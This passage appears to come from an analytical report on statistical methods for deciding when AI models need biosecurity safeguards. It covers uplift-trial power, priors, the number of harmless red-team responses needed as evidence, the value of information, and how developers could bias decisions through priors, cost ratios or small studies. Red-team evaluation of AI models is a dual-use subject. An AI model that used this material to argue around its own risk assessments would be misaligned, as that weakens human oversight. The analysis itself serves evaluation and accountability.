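- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
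- what share would be caught or stopped
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to start an epidemic
- how many people would die if it did

In the main scenario, AI enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. The annual probability of an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. That adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at about $100 billion. Eleven reviewers gave somewhat lower estimates, with the probability rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. The estimates are very uncertain, and Righetti's 90% range for the probability with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%.

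A gain of 10 percentage points is therefore a more meaningful cut-off than an odds ratio of 2. At Active Site's baseline of 6.6%, this gain corresponds to an odds ratio of 2.8. The probability of a gain that large is 12% under the forecast prior, 3% under the flat prior and 0.3% under the sceptical prior. The comparison is rough because the trial's core tasks were simpler than making influenza and did not involve attack planning.

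If safeguards would prevent all of the $100 billion in expected annual damage, they are worth adding when:

probability of the uplift > cost of the safeguards / damage they would prevent

Safeguards costing $10 billion a year would give a threshold of 10%, and safeguards costing $1 billion would give 1%. At 1%, the safeguards are worthwhile under the flat prior as well as the forecast prior. Their cost includes the research that scientists lose when a model refuses a legitimate question. If the safeguards stopped only half of the damage, each threshold would double.

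The Forecasting Research Institute survey described earlier asked respondents directly how imagined trial results would change their estimates of outbreak risk. Success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it raised the median estimate of annual risk from 0.3% to 0.7%, and a 50% success rate with AI raised it to 1.3%. If each outbreak killed 100,000 people, the survey's death threshold for a large outbreak, the rise from 0.3% to 0.7% would mean 400 more expected deaths a year. That is one-thirtieth of Righetti's figure, mostly because Righetti assumes far more deaths per epidemic.

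The survey's answers also do not measure the effect of releasing one model. A finding that novices did well with AI is also evidence about other companies' models and about how hard the laboratory work is, so some of the added risk would remain even if the tested model were never released. A developer that used the full rise of 0.4 percentage points as the harm from a miss would therefore overstate how much risk its own safeguards could prevent.

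### Planning a trial under uncertainty

The Active Site planners wanted 90% power to detect a difference between success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which required about 75 people per arm. Forecasters expected lower success rates and a smaller difference. With the same approximation and a one-sided 5% test, the power was 77% under the median forecasts of 12% and 27%, and 46% under the superforecasters' 8% and 16%. After the trial, the team calculated that it would have had 73% power at the observed baseline even if the true odds ratio had been 3 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

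Each of these figures treats one guess about the success rates as certain. Assurance is the power averaged over a prior for the success rates:

assurance = average over the prior of (probability of a positive result at each baseline and effect)

With the forecast prior for the effect and the earlier baseline prior centred on 12%, the assurance of the Active Site trial was about 65%. Doubling the number of participants would have raised it to about 79%, and quadrupling it to about 87%. No sample size could raise it above 98%, because the forecast prior leaves a 2% chance that AI does not help. With a prior centred on no effect, the limit would be 50%.

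Average power can also hide a wide spread. Even if the baseline was exactly 12%, the forecast prior gives a one-in-ten chance that the trial's power was below 20%. Kunzmann and colleagues suggest instead setting a minimum power and a minimum probability of reaching it, given that the effect is large enough to matter. This keeps a team from planning around an optimistic average.

They also note that the right definition of success depends on whose interests are at stake. A drug company focused on the short term may want any positive result, whereas a regulator wants positive results that are correct. In uplift research the incentive is reversed, because a developer may hope for a negative result. Under a rule that requires statistical significance, the developer can make a negative result more likely by running a smaller study.

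For that reason, an uplift team should also consider, when planning a study, how likely it is to reassure decision-makers if AI makes no difference. Suppose a decision-maker starts with the forecast prior and will accept a model without safeguards only if the probability that the odds ratio exceeds 2 falls below 10%. With Active Site's precision, meeting that criterion would require an observed odds ratio below about 0.25. If AI made no difference, the trial would meet the criterion only 2% of the time. The chance rises to 51% with four times as much information and 93% with ten times as much.

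At the success rates Active Site observed, getting ten times as much information would require about 1,500 participants. A study of an easier outcome could be much smaller. Cell culture, where most participants succeeded, gave about four times as much information as the core tasks. But cell culture is only one part of the work, so the team would have to judge how uplift on that task relates to uplift on the whole sequence. They could express that judgment as a prior, which may be easier to justify than the budget for a study of 1,500 novices.

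Red-team tests that count successes need a similar calculation. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives how many harmless responses in a row would provide a required strength of evidence. If τ is the factor by which the evidence must multiply the odds that the model is dangerous, the number is:

n = ln τ / ln[(1 − dangerous rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]

Suppose a dangerous model gives harmful help 1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.5% of the time. An official who thinks the two are equally likely, and needs the probability of danger to fall to 10%, must see about 440 harmless responses (τ = 1/9). An official who starts with a 20% probability of danger needs only about 160. If harmful help is ten times rarer in both models, the first official needs about 4,400.

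A better test can replace many prompts. In one of Kaur's examples, a skilled attack campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign multiplies the odds of danger by 0.1/0.9, which is the required factor of 1/9. Kaur chose those rates for illustration, and a team would need evidence that its own campaign separates the two kinds of model as well as this. A campaign that succeeds equally often against both kinds provides no evidence about whether a model is dangerous, however high its success rate.

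### Whether another trial is worth running

A trial can improve a decision only if some possible result would change it. The table shows what a trial as precise as the Active Site trial would be worth to a forecaster and to a sceptic, with the priors given above, if nobody had yet run that trial. It uses the same 10% threshold for the probability that the odds ratio is above 2, and treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. Values are multiples of the loss from one false alarm.

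| Prior | Decision without a trial | Chance that the trial changes it | Expected value of the trial | False-alarm cost at which a $1.9 million trial breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Add safeguards | 0.2% | 0.0007 | about $3 billion |
| Sceptical | No safeguards | 28% | 0.31 | about $6 million |

The forecaster starts so far above the threshold that almost no result from such a small trial would be reassuring enough to change the decision. The sceptic starts just below it, at 8%, and would add safeguards after observing an odds ratio of about 1.7 or more. So the trial is worth much more to the sceptic, even though the forecaster expects a larger effect. A flat prior can't be used to calculate a comparable value for the trial, because it gives no indication of which results are likely in advance.

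Anthropic applies an informal version of this reasoning. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, the company says it may omit uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would probably not change its assessment of the risk. Omitting the trials is sensible if the safeguards will stay in place whatever the results. But a developer could use the same judgment to avoid looking for unwelcome evidence, so it should publish the probability and the threshold behind that judgment.

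The calculation leaves out what a trial contributes to later decisions. METR argues that Active Site's result was valuable partly because it established how novices perform without AI, which experts had disagreed about. That baseline will make a gain of 15 percentage points in a future trial easier to interpret. METR also notes that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing an additional model is relatively cheap. It suggests that companies pool funding or that government institutes run the trials.

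Timing limits what a trial can contribute to any one release. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deploying it, while a laboratory trial takes months. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that companies use for each release. This works only if a company can tighten safeguards after release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. It does not work for a model with downloadable weights, because nobody can recall them. Failing to detect a serious risk in such a model does more harm, so the probability threshold should be lower.

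METR also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since classifiers that block dangerous requests can take months to develop. Once the safeguards are built, a false alarm leads only to running expenses and inconvenience for users, which also lowers the threshold for switching them on.

### Who should choose the prior

A developer bears much of the loss from a false alarm, through lost sales and frustrated users, while the public bears most of the loss from a miss. Suppose a miss causes nine times the loss of a false alarm, and the developer bears all of the loss from a false alarm but only a tenth of the loss from a miss. The threshold that minimises the developer's expected loss is then 1/(1 + 0.9), or 53%, instead of 10%. At that threshold, the developer would not add safeguards after the Active Site result under any of the three priors. A developer can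 therefore bias the decision through the ratio of losses it uses, without changing the prior.

It can also tilt the prior in ways that look reasonable. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier Anthropic model, had a 1.53-fold uplift in the same kind of trial that Opus 4 was tested in. An analyst could centre the prior for Opus 4 on that figure, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale. This prior would pass a test for prior-data conflict, yet it would lower the probability that the uplift exceeded 2.8-fold from 29–43% to 3–6%. If the threshold for adding safeguards were a 10% probability, the choice of prior would have reversed the decision to add them. There is no sign that Anthropic considered such a prior, and an obvious objection is that a newer model is likely to help more.

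Preregistration would stop a team from choosing such a prior after seeing the results. The Active Site team registered the trial before participants started and the analysis plan before learning who was in which arm. A team that intends to use a posterior for a decision should register the level of uplift that matters, the cost ratio and the outcome they apply to, as well as the prior. Preregistration would not stop the team from setting a lenient cut-off or, as noted earlier, recruiting sympathetic experts.

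Using people independent of the developer addresses those problems better. An outside organisation could elicit the prior, as the Forecasting Research Institute did when it collected forecasts of the Active Site trial. The developer's staff could supply evidence and publish their own prior beside the outside organisation's. A regulator or another publicly accountable body would be more appropriate for setting the cost ratio, because the ratio concerns how much risk the public should bear, and experts in biology or forecasting have no special authority over that.

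Funding can complicate a study's independence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the Active Site trial and had one representative on its advisory board. Funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it. This arrangement is reasonable, and the trial's report discloses it.

A team that publishes several priors still needs a rule for what to do when they lead to different decisions. It could add safeguards if any registered prior gives a probability above the threshold. This reduces the chance of missing a real risk but lets the most worried panel force safeguards on its own. The team could instead mix the priors with fixed starting weights. After the Active Site trial, an equal mixture of the forecast and sceptical priors gives a 12% probability that the odds ratio exceeds 2, just above the threshold. Lowering the forecast prior's starting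 weight from 50% to 40% would reduce that probability to 9% and reverse the decision, so the team has to register the weights too.

Outside reviewers can check choices that registration leaves open. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that the model probably cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. But it objects that this conclusion rests on the judgments of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons, and that Anthropic disclosed no third-party assessment of those risks. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on non-public material, was less favourable. It found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Reviewers of an elicited prior should see any priors the team discarded, as well as the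 published ones.
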